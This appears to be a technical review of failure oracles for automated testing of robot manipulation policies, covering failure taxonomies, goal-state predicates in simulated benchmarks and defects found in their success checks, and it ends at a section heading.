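# Failure oracles for robot manipulation: temporal logic, task predicates and vision-language judges

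## What a failure oracle does in an automated search

Household robots increasingly run on learned controllers, called policies. A policy takes camera images, the robot's state and an instruction like "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs motion commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a neural network already trained to relate images to text. Developers can't tell from the network's weights where a policy will fail, so they run it, mostly in simulation, and watch what it does. A few hand-picked scenes are weak evidence of how it will perform in a new kitchen, so developers use a program to search for scenes in which it fails.

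That program needs a failure oracle, which is any procedure that takes a rollout (one complete run of the policy in one scene) and returns a verdict on whether, or how badly, it failed. The word "oracle" comes from software testing and does not imply that the verdict is right.

### The search loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general scheme, whose applications include cars and aircraft. An adversary picks a disturbance x, the simulator turns it into a trajectory f(x), and the trajectory either satisfies a property ψ or violates it. Falsification means finding an x for which f(x) violates ψ. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside, so the approach suits large neural networks. The simplest method is to draw disturbances at random, but most runs find no failure when failures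 are rare, so most methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbances.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for robot manipulation. An optimiser proposes eight scenes at a time. Each scene is a list of 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and lamp, and the colours of the table and its reflections. Some proposed scenes don't match the instruction. For example, the robot may have to pick up the bowl next to the plate when the bowl is somewhere else. A repair step moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes the scene match the instruction.

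Then the policy runs four times in each scene. After every rollout the program calls the oracle, here a success indicator that returns 1 or 0. The scene's score is the share of the four rollouts that failed, but if all four failed, the program sets the score to zero, because the team wanted scenes that the policy can still sometimes manage. The optimiser shifts towards scenes that score higher than earlier ones which produced similar activity inside the policy, and proposes the next eight. With a budget of 3,200 rollouts, or 800 scenes, the search found hundreds of scenes in which the policy failed at least once but not always. The three policies under test succeed on 96 to 98 per cent of attempts at the same tasks in their default layout.

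The optimiser receives only a score and a summary of the policy's internal activity, which keeps the scenes varied. All its information about failure comes through the oracle. If the oracle passes rollouts in which half the water lands on the floor, scenes that cause spills score zero and the search moves away from them. If it wrongly fails good rollouts whenever the light is dim, the search moves towards dim scenes and reports a weakness that the policy does not have.

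This system also uses the verdicts to select training data. For each scene where some rollouts passed and others failed, the program keeps the shortest one that passed, and the team fine-tunes the policy on these rollouts. If the oracle misses a spill, that rollout could become a training example.

A person could watch every rollout and judge whether it failed. For a few dozen videos that is probably the best oracle available, but it does not scale to thousands. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models as judges of robot video and reports that an automatic verdict costs about $0.03 and takes about 7 seconds. At that rate, judging the 3,200 rollouts above would cost just under $100 and take a little over six hours one at a time, or less in parallel.

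### Why a household task has no single specification

Software testers have faced this problem for decades. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester can easily run it on 1900 and get "false", but must know from another source that 1900 was not a leap year to tell whether the output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They also observe that nearly four decades of progress in generating test inputs had done nothing to solve the problem of checking outputs. Similarly, using a better optimiser to search for robot failures does not fix a bad oracle.

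Failure is easy to define for some systems. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft, which must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. This rule covers every flight, and engineers can write it down before testing. For simple properties like collision avoidance, the search can also use the distance at closest approach as a guide, since a smaller distance means a worse encounter.

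Household tasks have no equally convenient oracle, because the specification changes with the instruction. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmark developers write an oracle by hand for each task and scenario, in one benchmark as separate specification files and in another as Python code inside the scene definition. An oracle for "put the bowl in the bottom drawer and close it" is useless for "put the cup on the shelf". People also phrase the same request in many ways and leave most of what they want unsaid, such as that a cup of water should still have the water in it when it reaches the shelf.

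Before a program can test even a simple instruction such as "pick up", someone has to define success numerically. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated benchmark in which "pick up" means lifting the object by at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames, and "move near" means ending within 5 centimetres of the other object. These thresholds are reasonable, but different ones would produce a different list of failures. When Zhao and colleagues moved to a real arm, they counted a trial as successful if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, whether or not it then lifted anything.

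Software testers can look for crashes without a specification, because a crash is nearly always an error, whatever the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. The closest equivalent in robotics is "do not collide", which works well for cars. But a manipulation robot has to touch things. To put a cup on a shelf, it must grip the cup and press it against the shelf, so the tester has to specify which contacts are allowed and how hard they can be.

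### Four rollouts and several verdicts

In the cup of water example, the search selects a scene where the cup is nearly full, a similar cup stands beside it, and a wine glass is close to the path to the shelf. The policy runs four times. In the first rollout, the robot gets the cup to the shelf but spills half the water. In the second, it chips the rim on the shelf edge before setting the cup down. In the third, it delivers the wrong cup. In the fourth, it delivers the right cup undamaged and without spilling, but carries it less than a centimetre from the wine glass.

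Three simple oracles could score this invented scene. The end-state check tests only whether the named cup is on the shelf at the end. The motion rule requires any cup the robot carries to stay upright and touch nothing on the way. The video judge is a vision-language model given the instruction and the recording.

| Rollout | End-state check | Motion rule | Video judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spills half the water | pass | fail | fail, if the spill is visible |
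| Chips the rim | pass | fail | uncertain: the chip is small |
| Takes the wrong cup | fail | pass | uncertain |
| Passes within a centimetre of the glass | pass | pass | probably pass |
| Score sent to the search | 0.25 | 0.50 | anywhere from 0 to 0.75 |

The owner of the kitchen would presumably count the first three rollouts as failures, for a score of 0.75. An owner who was fond of the wine glass might count all four, and under the rule of Zhao and colleagues that would reset the score to zero. The choice of oracle can therefore determine whether a scene looks like a rich source of failures or one to abandon. A near miss is a rollout that breaks no rule but comes within a small margin of doing so. Most people wouldn't call it a failure, but it strongly suggests that a slightly different scene would produce one.

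The uncertain entries have precedents. Saurabh and colleagues report a judge that passed a rollout in which the arm put a Coca-Cola can in the basket although the task called for the Pepsi. The judges also missed slight collisions in the middle of a run. End-state checks can be wrong too. In the work on *MANGO*, Valle and colleagues describe many rollouts that the check counted as successes even though the robot had dropped the object beside the cabinet and the closing door had pushed it in.

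Oracles disagree at similar rates in larger samples. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, applied two oracles to more than 23,000 rollouts of household tasks, one for whether the robot completed the task and one for whether it obeyed a set of safety rules along the way. Between 6 and 21 per cent of the successful rollouts broke a safety rule. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), human annotators graded rollouts that an automatic check had passed. On a "put in" task, the check passed 72 rollouts from one policy, π0, and 42 from another, SpatialVLA. The annotators rated 25 of π0's passing rollouts and 24 of SpatialVLA's as high quality, which nearly eliminated π0's lead.

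The metamorphic-testing experiments compared the usual check with an oracle that runs the policy twice, with a change between runs that should have a predictable effect on the robot's path. For example, using a synonym in the instruction should leave the path unchanged, while moving the target should shift it. The oracle flags the pair of runs if the paths differ by more or less than they should. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, 3,655 of the 9,320 pairs failed both tests, 640 failed only the usual check, and 3,527 failed only the path comparison. Doubling the tolerance cut that last figure to 1,991. Some of the failures found only by comparing paths surely wouldn't matter to an owner, since a robot may take a different path that is just as good. But the usual check also passed unstable grasps and minor collisions, which an owner might well mind.

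### What an oracle can see, and how to count its errors

Oracles disagree partly because they have different information. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, every contact and every force. This information is called privileged state because a real robot does not have it. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses it at every time step to track contacts, object motion and the state of the gripper and of fixtures such as drawers. The policy does not get this information, but the oracle can fairly use it because it judges the task rather than performing it. In a real kitchen, testers have to estimate the same quantities from cameras and other sensors, with errors. Privileged state also covers only the physics that the simulator models, so an oracle cannot detect a chipped cup if the simulated cup cannot break.

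To say how good an oracle is, one needs something to compare it with. Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody has access to it except in trivial cases. Robotics researchers mostly substitute human labels. Given such labels, every verdict falls into one of four cells:

| | The rollout failed | The rollout succeeded |
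|---|---|---|
| **Oracle reports a failure** | failure caught | false alarm |
| **Oracle passes the rollout** | miss | success cleared |

Passing the spill is a miss, and failing a clean delivery because a shadow on the shelf looked like a puddle is a false alarm. Papers use different terms for these errors, which can be confusing. Saurabh and colleagues treat success as the positive class, so their false positives are misses in the table above.

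People usually discover a false alarm because somebody eventually watches the video of the reported failure and finds nothing wrong. Hardly anyone reviews the rollouts that passed, so a miss may never be noticed.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor summary when failures are scarce. If 10 of 100 rollouts fail, an oracle that passes everything is right 90 times and has found nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two shares:

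balanced accuracy = ½ × (failures caught ÷ all failures + successes cleared ÷ all successes)

An oracle that passes every attempt has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, the same as a coin flip. In a pilot experiment by Saurabh and colleagues, four open-source models declared every video a success. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) used balanced accuracy to compare 13 video judges on 2,197 manipulation attempts, most of them by real robots. The best scored 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. According to the paper, research teams typically treat such verdicts as ground truth.

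### Three positions and five questions

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of oracle. Some use predicates, true-or-false tests on simulator state such as "the cup is on the shelf", because these take little compute and are exact and repeatable. Others write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time, and check the whole motion against them, because most of what can go wrong with the water happens before the cup reaches the shelf. A third group gives the instruction and the video to a vision-language model, which needs neither privileged state nor a new rule for every task.

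Five questions help distinguish these oracles. How often is each oracle wrong, and how much does that distort the number of failures a search reports? Does the search need a graded score, such as the distance to the wine glass, or is a pass/fail result enough? Can the oracle detect physical damage, such as spilled water or a chipped rim? Will a search that looks for reported failures end up collecting the oracle's mistakes instead of real failures? Can any oracle catch a failure that nobody thought to write down?

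## Kinds of failure in household manipulation

Before choosing an oracle, a tester needs to know which failures it should catch. Robotics researchers have published several taxonomies of robot failures, mostly for purposes other than testing, such as helping a robot explain its mistakes or training a model to correct them. The taxonomies all include ordinary mistakes such as missed grasps, slips and misplaced objects, but they cover spills and breakage much less.

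### The published lists

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes a system that helps a robot explain its failures in words and then make a new plan. The system summarizes images, sound and the robot's state in text, and a large language model checks each subgoal against that summary. If a subgoal failed, the model looks for an execution failure, such as the robot dropping a full pot on the way to the stove. If the robot met every subgoal and the task still failed, the plan was probably wrong, as when the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second.

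Duan and colleagues defined seven categories of failure for AHA (2024), a vision-language model they trained to detect and explain failures. Six concern the robot's movements, and the other concerns its choice of object.

In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a set of failure videos, with questions and answers, to train a model that generates corrective instructions for a robot. They describe each stage of a task by the gripper's position, its orientation, how far it closes, which object it handles and when. A failure is a wrong value for one of these, or a missing stage. This definition suits their purpose because the error indicates the correction. For example, a gripper that is too far to the left needs to move right.

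In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check a robot's plan before the robot acts and each step after it is carried out. They created examples of failure by altering successful demonstrations. In simulation, they could change the robot's movement. The movements in recordings of real robots were fixed, so the researchers either changed the instruction to one that the movement did not fit or replaced the final image with the first, so that nothing seemed to have happened.

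*RoboFailAtlas* has the longest list of failure types. It is by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who wanted a better training reward. They ran a policy on 85 simulated tasks and revised their categories as they reviewed its failures.

| List | Categories |
|---|---|
| REFLECT | Planning failure; execution failure |
| AHA | Incomplete grasp; inadequate grip retention; misaligned keyframe (a key pose that is off target); incorrect rotation; missing rotation; wrong action sequence; wrong target object |
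| RoboFAC | Task planning: step omission, wrong object. Motion planning: position deviation, orientation deviation. Execution control: grasping error, timing error |
| Guardian | Planning: wrong object, wrong state or placement, wrong order, missing subtask, contradictory subtasks. Execution in simulation: gripper does not close, wrong state or placement, wrong object, imprecise grasp or push. Execution in real recordings: movement does not match the instruction, no progress |
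| RoboFailAtlas | 36 types: 5 instruction errors, 14 faults of physical interaction, 10 of prerequisites and coordination, 7 breaches of task constraints |

A team that injects failures gets only the kinds it thought of. To check their mix of injected failures, Pacaud and colleagues ran an existing policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures for each by hand and found a similar distribution. But the mix depends heavily on the task. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), misplaced objects account for 49 per cent of failures overall, but 45 per cent of failures in a tool-hanging task occur because the motion planner does not proceed, often because it has rejected every possible grasp. Lack of progress is common too. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes an evaluation in which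 the robot stood idle for 39 per cent of the control steps in failed episodes.

### Planning and execution

Engineers who want to repair a robot need to know whether the plan or the movement was at fault. This is hard to tell with a VLA, which may leave no written plan to inspect. Suppose the owner asks for the red cup and the robot brings the blue one. The robot may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have reached for the red cup and grasped the blue one beside it. Guardian lists "wrong object" under both planning and execution, and the two failures could look identical on video. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control* treats grasping a neighbouring object as an execution failure, but choosing the wrong receptacle as a failure to understand the task.

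*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) divides AHA's seven categories in a way that is more useful for an oracle. Six are control errors and one is semantic misalignment, meaning competent behaviour that does not match the instruction. A judge can often recognise a control error without understanding the instruction, for example when the gripper comes up empty. To recognise a semantic error, the judge has to compare the instruction with the movement. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is told to rotate a pink cube to the left, and it picks the correct cube but rotates it to the right. This division depends on what the judge has to know, so it works even when nobody can say what went wrong inside the policy.

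### Events and final conditions

RoboFailAtlas separates failure events, such as a slip, from unmet conditions, such as an object that never entered its container. It lists 36 types of event and, separately, 15 outcomes for unmet conditions. Annotators check the conditions after a step or at the end of the rollout. A badly placed cup can receive a label from each list. A further label records whether the robot recovered.

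A rollout can still succeed after a local failure if the robot recovers. In one example, the gripper slips off a microwave door, but the robot tries again and opens it. Of the 8,988 successful rollouts with detailed annotations, 379, or about 4 per cent, contained at least one local failure like this. An oracle that treats every slip as a failure would raise false alarms on many of these 379, since an owner presumably doesn't care that the robot needed two tries to open a door.

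In *A Controlled Study*, 93 per cent of the placement failures came from robot programs that finished without an error even though the object was in the wrong place. Checking the final scene would have caught these failures, which error messages would have missed. Guardian's execution check compares images from before and after each step, so it can detect a cup in the wrong place but not a collision that left no visible mark.

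### Reaching the goal and doing harm

*Failing Gracefully*, an anonymous manuscript on household robots, argues that most researchers treat failure as an incomplete task and overlook damage. The lists largely support this. AHA, RoboFAC and Guardian have no category for harm to the surroundings. Ye and colleagues discard simulated runs in which an unexpected collision changes the scene. This is reasonable if each video should contain a single known mistake, but it removes the runs that could show such damage, such as when the robot knocks over a wine glass.

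RoboFailAtlas does better, with categories for spillage, forbidden contact, disturbed objects and physical quantities that exceed a limit. Most of these apply only if the task includes an explicit rule. "Prohibited spillage", for instance, requires an active rule against spilling, so if the only instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", the label doesn't apply even when half the water lands on the floor. One category, contact-induced disturbance, needs no rule and covers objects that the robot unexpectedly displaces or overturns.

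Peng and colleagues score the goal and the harm separately, which gives four possible outcomes. The examples here use the cup of water.

| | No safety rule broken | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | Safe success: the cup is on the shelf and still full | Unsafe success: the cup is on the shelf and half the water is on the floor |
| **Goal not reached** | Safe failure: the gripper closes on air and the robot stops | Unsafe failure: the robot drops the cup on the way |

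An end-state check can tell the two rows apart but not the two columns, and the reverse is true of an oracle that tests only the safety rules.

A robot that never moves counts as a safe failure because the safety rules are prohibitions, such as "never topple a glass" or "do not lift the jar until the lid is on". A motionless robot violates neither. Peng and colleagues could have worded the jar rule to require that the lid eventually go on, which would make an idle robot unsafe. But then a robot could break a safety rule merely by leaving part of the task undone, so the safety and task scores would no longer be independent.

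They call a rollout vacuously safe if the arm never touches an object relevant to the task. Policies that had not trained on their tasks looked 78 to 83 per cent safe while completing at most 1.8 per cent of them, and between half and four-fifths of that apparent safety was vacuous. The remedy is to count violations only among rollouts in which the robot engages, meaning that it touches a relevant object. The overall rate then splits into two factors:

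share of rollouts with a violation = share that engage × share of engaged rollouts with a violation

After fine-tuning, π0 broke the rules in 23.8 per cent of all rollouts, up from 16.7 per cent, but its violation rate fell among engaged rollouts, those in which the robot touched an object. It handled objects far more often after fine-tuning, so it had more chances to break the rules. Contact is a crude threshold for engagement, however, because a robot that brushes against the cup and then freezes also counts as engaged.

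In an automated search, an oracle that checks only for safety violations would miss a scene where the policy freezes, while one that checks only whether the goal was reached would give that scene the highest failure rate. A tester who wants to find both kinds of failure needs both checks and should keep their results separate.

The four outcomes also leave out how bad the harm is. *Failing Gracefully* gives the example of hot coffee, which is more dangerous to spill than iced water. The paper multiplies the probability of a harmful interaction by a severity factor that depends on what the robot is carrying and what it might hit.

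### What evidence each failure needs

Some failures at the point of contact are hard to see. A gripper that squeezes a cup hard enough to crack it may look like one that holds it gently. Sound can help identify events that the camera misses. When Liu and colleagues removed audio from their system, it correctly explained 50 per cent of real-world execution failures, down from 69 per cent, although their real-world set held only 30 failures of all kinds.

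Spills, breakage, wrong objects and near misses each require a different combination of evidence to detect. In the table below, "essential" means that an oracle cannot give a reliable verdict without that evidence.

| Failure | Final pose | Whole trajectory | Force | Fluid state | Instruction meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | Not enough: an upright cup may be half empty | Helps: shows tilting and jolts | Helps a little: a lighter cup has lost water | Essential | Helps: the task may be to pour |
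| Breakage | Not enough, unless pieces come apart | Helps: shows drops and knocks | Essential if the simulated object cannot break | Not needed | Helps: the task may be to crack an egg |
| Wrong object | Usually enough, given each object's identity | Essential if the robot puts the wrong object back | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| Near miss | Not enough | Essential | Essential if the margin is one of force | Essential if the water nearly spilled | Helps: shows which contacts belong to the task |

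For a spill, the fluid state is the location of the water. The cup's pose does not determine this, because a tilted cup may have been empty and a level one can spill if the robot stops suddenly.

If a simulated cup cannot break, the oracle has to compare the force on it with an estimate of the force a real cup would survive. RoboFailAtlas has no category for breakage. Its closest category is exceeding a physical limit, which requires a reliable measurement and a threshold in the task. *REFLECT* includes "broken" among the possible states of a simulated mug, but the only states it lists for the mug in its physical toy kitchen are filled with coffee and empty.

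An oracle needs the instruction to detect a wrong object, because the blue cup on the shelf is wrong only if the instruction asked for something else. Apparent damage can also be part of success, depending on the instruction. For example, one task in *REFLECT* is to fry an egg, which requires cracking it.

Near misses are absent from AHA, RoboFAC, Guardian and RoboFailAtlas, presumably because these lists classify things that went wrong. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) includes a similar task, in which a model has to find the video frame that marks an impending failure. But in a near miss no failure follows, as when a robot carries a cup less than a centimetre from a wine glass without touching it. To detect this, the oracle has to measure the smallest distance between the two over the whole trajectory and compare it with a threshold that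 someone has chosen.

### Where the lists disagree

Researchers use "failure" to mean different things. The manuscript *Failing Gracefully* is about faults in the robot, such as a stuck joint or a noisy sensor. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a paper on how people respond to robot failures, describes an earlier taxonomy that separates performance errors from social ones, such as interrupting someone at the wrong moment. An oracle for manipulation has to judge the effects on the task and the household, so a stuck joint matters only if it harms one of them.

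Lists of manipulation errors classify the same mistake differently. Performing actions in the wrong order is a planning failure in Guardian, but Grislain and colleagues count AHA's "wrong action sequence" as a control error. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) groups it with failures to follow the instruction. RoboFailAtlas puts it under prerequisites and coordination, and RoboFAC has categories for omitted steps and bad timing but none for wrong order. Counts of "planning failures" from two papers are therefore not comparable unless someone relabels the rollouts.

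There is little evidence on how consistently people apply any of these lists. A team that injects a failure already knows its label, so it doesn't need to check whether two people would choose the same one. Ye and colleagues did measure agreement between annotators, but on the quality of the annotations, rated on a four-level scale, rather than on failure categories. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

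RoboFailAtlas comes closest to measuring this. Two people reviewed the same rollouts and agreed 92.5 per cent of the time, though the paper does not describe how that figure was calculated. Labels from Gemini, Google's vision-language model, reached 82.2 per cent agreement with the final human labels. This second figure is an average over rollouts, where each rollout's score is the number of labels found in both sets divided by the number found in either. A rollout with no failure labels in either set counts as full agreement, so clean successes raise the average. The average also covers 51 different labels, so Gemini and the human reviewers could agree well on missed grasps and poorly on spills without much effect on the total.

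## Hand-written checks of the goal state

The most common oracle for household tasks is a short description of the finished scene. A developer writes one for each task, and a program compares it with the simulator's privileged state while the robot works. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines seven simulated benchmarks of robot manipulation, all of which judge success with rules about the simulator's state. Anyone who searches for failures in one of these benchmarks therefore already has an oracle.

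### How a goal becomes a formula

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, states its goals in a language called BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language). *BEHAVIOR* (2021), which introduced the language, contrasts it with PDDL, an older language for automated planning that has symbols for the actions an agent can take. BDDL describes only states of the world. An activity counts as done when its goal, a logical expression, is true, regardless of how the robot got there.

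In *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), lay annotators wrote the task definitions in a visual editor. For putting away Halloween decorations, the goal is that every decoration is inside the cabinet. The annotators choose words such as "inside", which the simulator's developers define numerically.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses similar files for 130 tasks. Each goal is a conjunction, a list of predicates that must all be true. Some predicates describe one object, such as Open(X), and others relate two, such as On(A, B) or In(A, B).

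*RoboCasa*, a kitchen benchmark, defines its checks in Python. Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024) asked language models to suggest 75 of its 100 tasks, changed or dropped suggestions with logical flaws, and then wrote the code. Its successor, *RoboCasa365* (2026), has 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens. A Python check can combine any quantities the simulator holds, which a fixed list of predicates can't, but a reader has to trace the code to learn what the check requires.

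### From words to geometry

Li and colleagues publish the test behind each BEHAVIOR-1K predicate. These are some of the ones a kitchen task needs most:

| Predicate | When it is true |
|---|---|
| InsideOf(a, b) | Two perpendicular lines through a's centre of mass each hit b in both directions |
| OnTopOf(a, b) | b is directly below a, no part of b is directly above a, and the two touch |
| NextTo(a, b) | b is level with a, and the gap between them is below a threshold that grows with their size |
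| Open(a) | At least one relevant joint is more than 5 per cent of its range past the lower limit |
| Cooked(a) | The highest temperature a has reached is above its cooking point and below its burning point |

For a bowl in a drawer, a line from left to right hits both side walls, and a line from front to back hits the front and back panels, so the bowl counts as inside. Because the test uses only an object's centre of mass, a long spoon could stick out over the edge and still count as inside.

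The rule for an open joint, where q is the joint's current position, is:

q > q_lower + 0.05 × (q_upper − q_lower)

A drawer that slides 40 centimetres counts as open once it is more than 2 centimetres out. In an earlier version of BEHAVIOR, a cut-off like this let a robot finish a window-opening task by opening the window very slightly. Li and colleagues responded by giving "closed" its own test instead of treating it as "not open". When an annotator writes "not open", the program substitutes "closed", so a window that is barely ajar can count as neither open nor closed.

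LIBERO's thresholds are simpler. They are joint ranges and box-shaped regions, according to *OpenRUA* (2026), which analyses how language-model agents fail at robot tasks. An object counts as in the drawer if it is inside the box that marks the drawer's interior. Valle and colleagues report that LIBERO's "in" predicate also requires the object to touch the container.

The Cooked predicate differs from the others in the table because it depends on the past. A chicken leg that has cooled on the plate still counts as cooked because the simulator stores the leg's highest temperature so far. A goal check can therefore cover part of the robot's history if the simulator is set up in advance to record it.

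### The case for these checks

The main argument for a goal check is that it needs no perception. A camera may not show whether a peg is fully in its hole, but the simulator stores the peg's exact position. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the robot's own sensors gave an easily obtained success signal. The researchers used the object's true pose relative to its target to find the runs in which that signal was wrong.

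These checks also give the same verdict every time on the same recorded states, so a developer who corrects a check can rescore old recordings without running the policy again. This is particularly useful after a long search, which may have produced thousands of rollouts.

Simulator-state predicates also usually need little computation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which compares the judges in current use, rates their cost as very low. A video judge needs recorded video, and Chen and colleagues found that recording raised the time per episode on the RoboTwin benchmark from 86 to 160 seconds. Some predicates do slow the simulation, because they depend on extra states such as temperature. In a house with 621 objects, the BEHAVIOR-1K simulator ran at 26 steps per second while updating such states and at 55 without the updates. Predicates about positions and contacts don't need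 these updates, because the physics engine already computes both.

Finally, people can read these checks. If a check gives a strange verdict, a developer can find the line responsible and change it, which nobody can do with a neural network. People found most of the known faults in these checks by reading the code.

These checks are exact only about the simulated world. Chen and colleagues found that the hammer in one RoboTwin task weighed 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600 grams. After they corrected the masses, the success rate of an unmodified policy fell from 79 to 27 per cent. Even if the check was right about every run in both versions, the first result would be a poor guide to how the robot handles a real hammer.

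### Four attempts at the drawer task

One LIBERO task is to put a black bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer and then close the drawer. Valle and colleagues give its goal, which in slightly simplified notation is:

In(black bowl, bottom drawer region) ∧ Closed(bottom drawer)

The symbol ∧ means "and". *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives the limit for this task as 520 actions, at 20 per second, so the robot has 26 seconds. The simulation stops as soon as both predicates are true. The rule for the whole run is therefore:

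pass if, at some step t ≤ 520, both predicates are true in state s_t

A run passes at the first state that satisfies the formula, although people call this an end-state check. Both predicates must be true at the same step. A robot fails if it closes the drawer, opens it again, puts the bowl in and then stops, even though each predicate was true at some point.

Suppose the drawer starts open and the policy makes four attempts:

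| What happens | In | Closed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot places the bowl in the drawer and closes it | true | true | pass |
| The robot places the bowl in the drawer and leaves it half open | true | false | fail |
| The robot leaves the bowl on the table and closes the empty drawer | false | true | fail |
| The robot drops the bowl beside the cabinet, and the closing drawer pushes it inside | true | true | pass |

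The first three verdicts are clearly right. The last attempt is an invented example of the accidental successes that Valle and colleagues saw. The robot dropped the bowl and succeeded only because the bowl happened to land in the right place. One could defend the pass, since the owner got a bowl in a closed drawer as requested. But a tester would want to know about the drop, because the robot would probably fail if the bowl landed a few centimetres further away.

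If the bowl ends up in the same position in the first and last attempts, any test of that final state must give both the same result, whatever its thresholds. To tell the attempts apart, the check needs some information about how the bowl got there.

Chen and colleagues added such information to a RoboTwin task in which the robot should pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. One policy knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that counted as the bin. The researchers then required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls, which cut that policy's success rate from 28 to 22 per cent. The policy was a faster, approximate version of another one, whose score stayed at 24 per cent, so its apparent advantage disappeared.

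### What goes wrong in practice

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checks for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. A language model read each instruction and the code of its check, and proposed situations in which the check's result would not match the instruction. It then wrote a short program to create each situation in the simulator and ran the original check on it. A separate model looked at images of the result, without seeing the code, and decided whether the check was wrong.

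Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the visual review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 of the 142 tasks. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 defects. The true number could be higher because the model proposed at most four situations per task.

| Defect | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a condition in the instruction | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
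| Reads an indirect signal instead of the physical state | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Adds a requirement that the instruction does not state | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Accepts too large a region | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Declares success too early | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **All defects** | **31** | **18** | **12** | **61** |
| Defects that cause misses | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| Defects that cause false alarms | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |

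**Thresholds and indirect signals.** In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup. LIBERO's containment test has also produced false successes, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions that an extension, LIBERO-X, has a new predicate to remove them. Many RoboTwin checks read the command sent to the gripper rather than the position of its fingers. In one case, the check passed a run as soon as the program sent the command to let go, while the gripper was still holding the object 21 centimetres above its stand.

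The choice between sensible thresholds can change which of two policies looks better. In a RoboTwin scanning task, Chen and colleagues varied how far off-centre the object could be for a run to count as a success. With a tolerance of 25 millimetres, the original policy succeeded in 31 per cent of runs and a faster version in 36 per cent. At 50 millimetres, the original succeeded in 58 per cent and the faster version in 50 per cent. The task instruction doesn't specify a tolerance, so neither result is the correct one.

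**Success that does not last.** Because the simulation stops at the first state that passes, an attempt can count as a success while the object is still falling through the target region. Song and colleagues found a check that accepted a stack of three blocks that was already toppling. To fix this, they require the goal to hold for one second, which would be 20 consecutive steps at LIBERO's control rate. Huang and colleagues similarly use short windows in their safety monitors to filter out momentary simulator noise. The requirement is sensible and easy to add, but it addresses only 3 of the 61 defects. It wouldn't affect the bowl that the drawer pushed inside, because that bowl stays where it is.

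**Equivalent outcomes.** A check can also reject a good result. In one RoboTwin task, the robot must place a shoe on a mat, and the check also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. Another check rejected a stapler on its mat for being turned by 5 degrees. These requirements often come from the demonstrations that developers use to validate a check. If the expert always puts the shoe down facing left, a check that requires this will pass every demonstration, and nobody will notice the problem until a policy places the shoe facing another way.

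Policies trained on the same demonstrations tend to copy the unstated habit, which hides the fault in the check. When Chen and colleagues changed the check to accept both directions, the original policy's success rate rose from 65 to 74 per cent. A faster version had reproduced the expert's orientation more often, and its success rate rose only from 68 to 69 per cent.

**A goal check covers only the objects in its formula.** The drawer formula includes only a bowl and a drawer, so if the robot knocks over a wine glass on the way, both predicates can still be true and the run passes. Such a run can complete its task and still break the safety rules of Peng and colleagues. A developer could require everything else to stay where it was, but that would be too strict when the robot has to move a plate to reach the bowl.

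Li and colleagues leave disturbance out of the goal and report it separately, as the total distance that the robot caused objects to move. In a rubbish-collection task, one policy moved objects by 12.3 metres on average, and a version with memory moved them by 10.8 metres. A policy that failed completely scored 0.00, the best possible score. The totals presumably include the rubbish that the robot was supposed to carry, so they do not show how much of the movement was unwanted.

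A goal can also name the wrong object. *OpenRUA* reports nine LIBERO failures in which the instruction specified the left moka pot but the check tested the other one.

### How much the errors change the results

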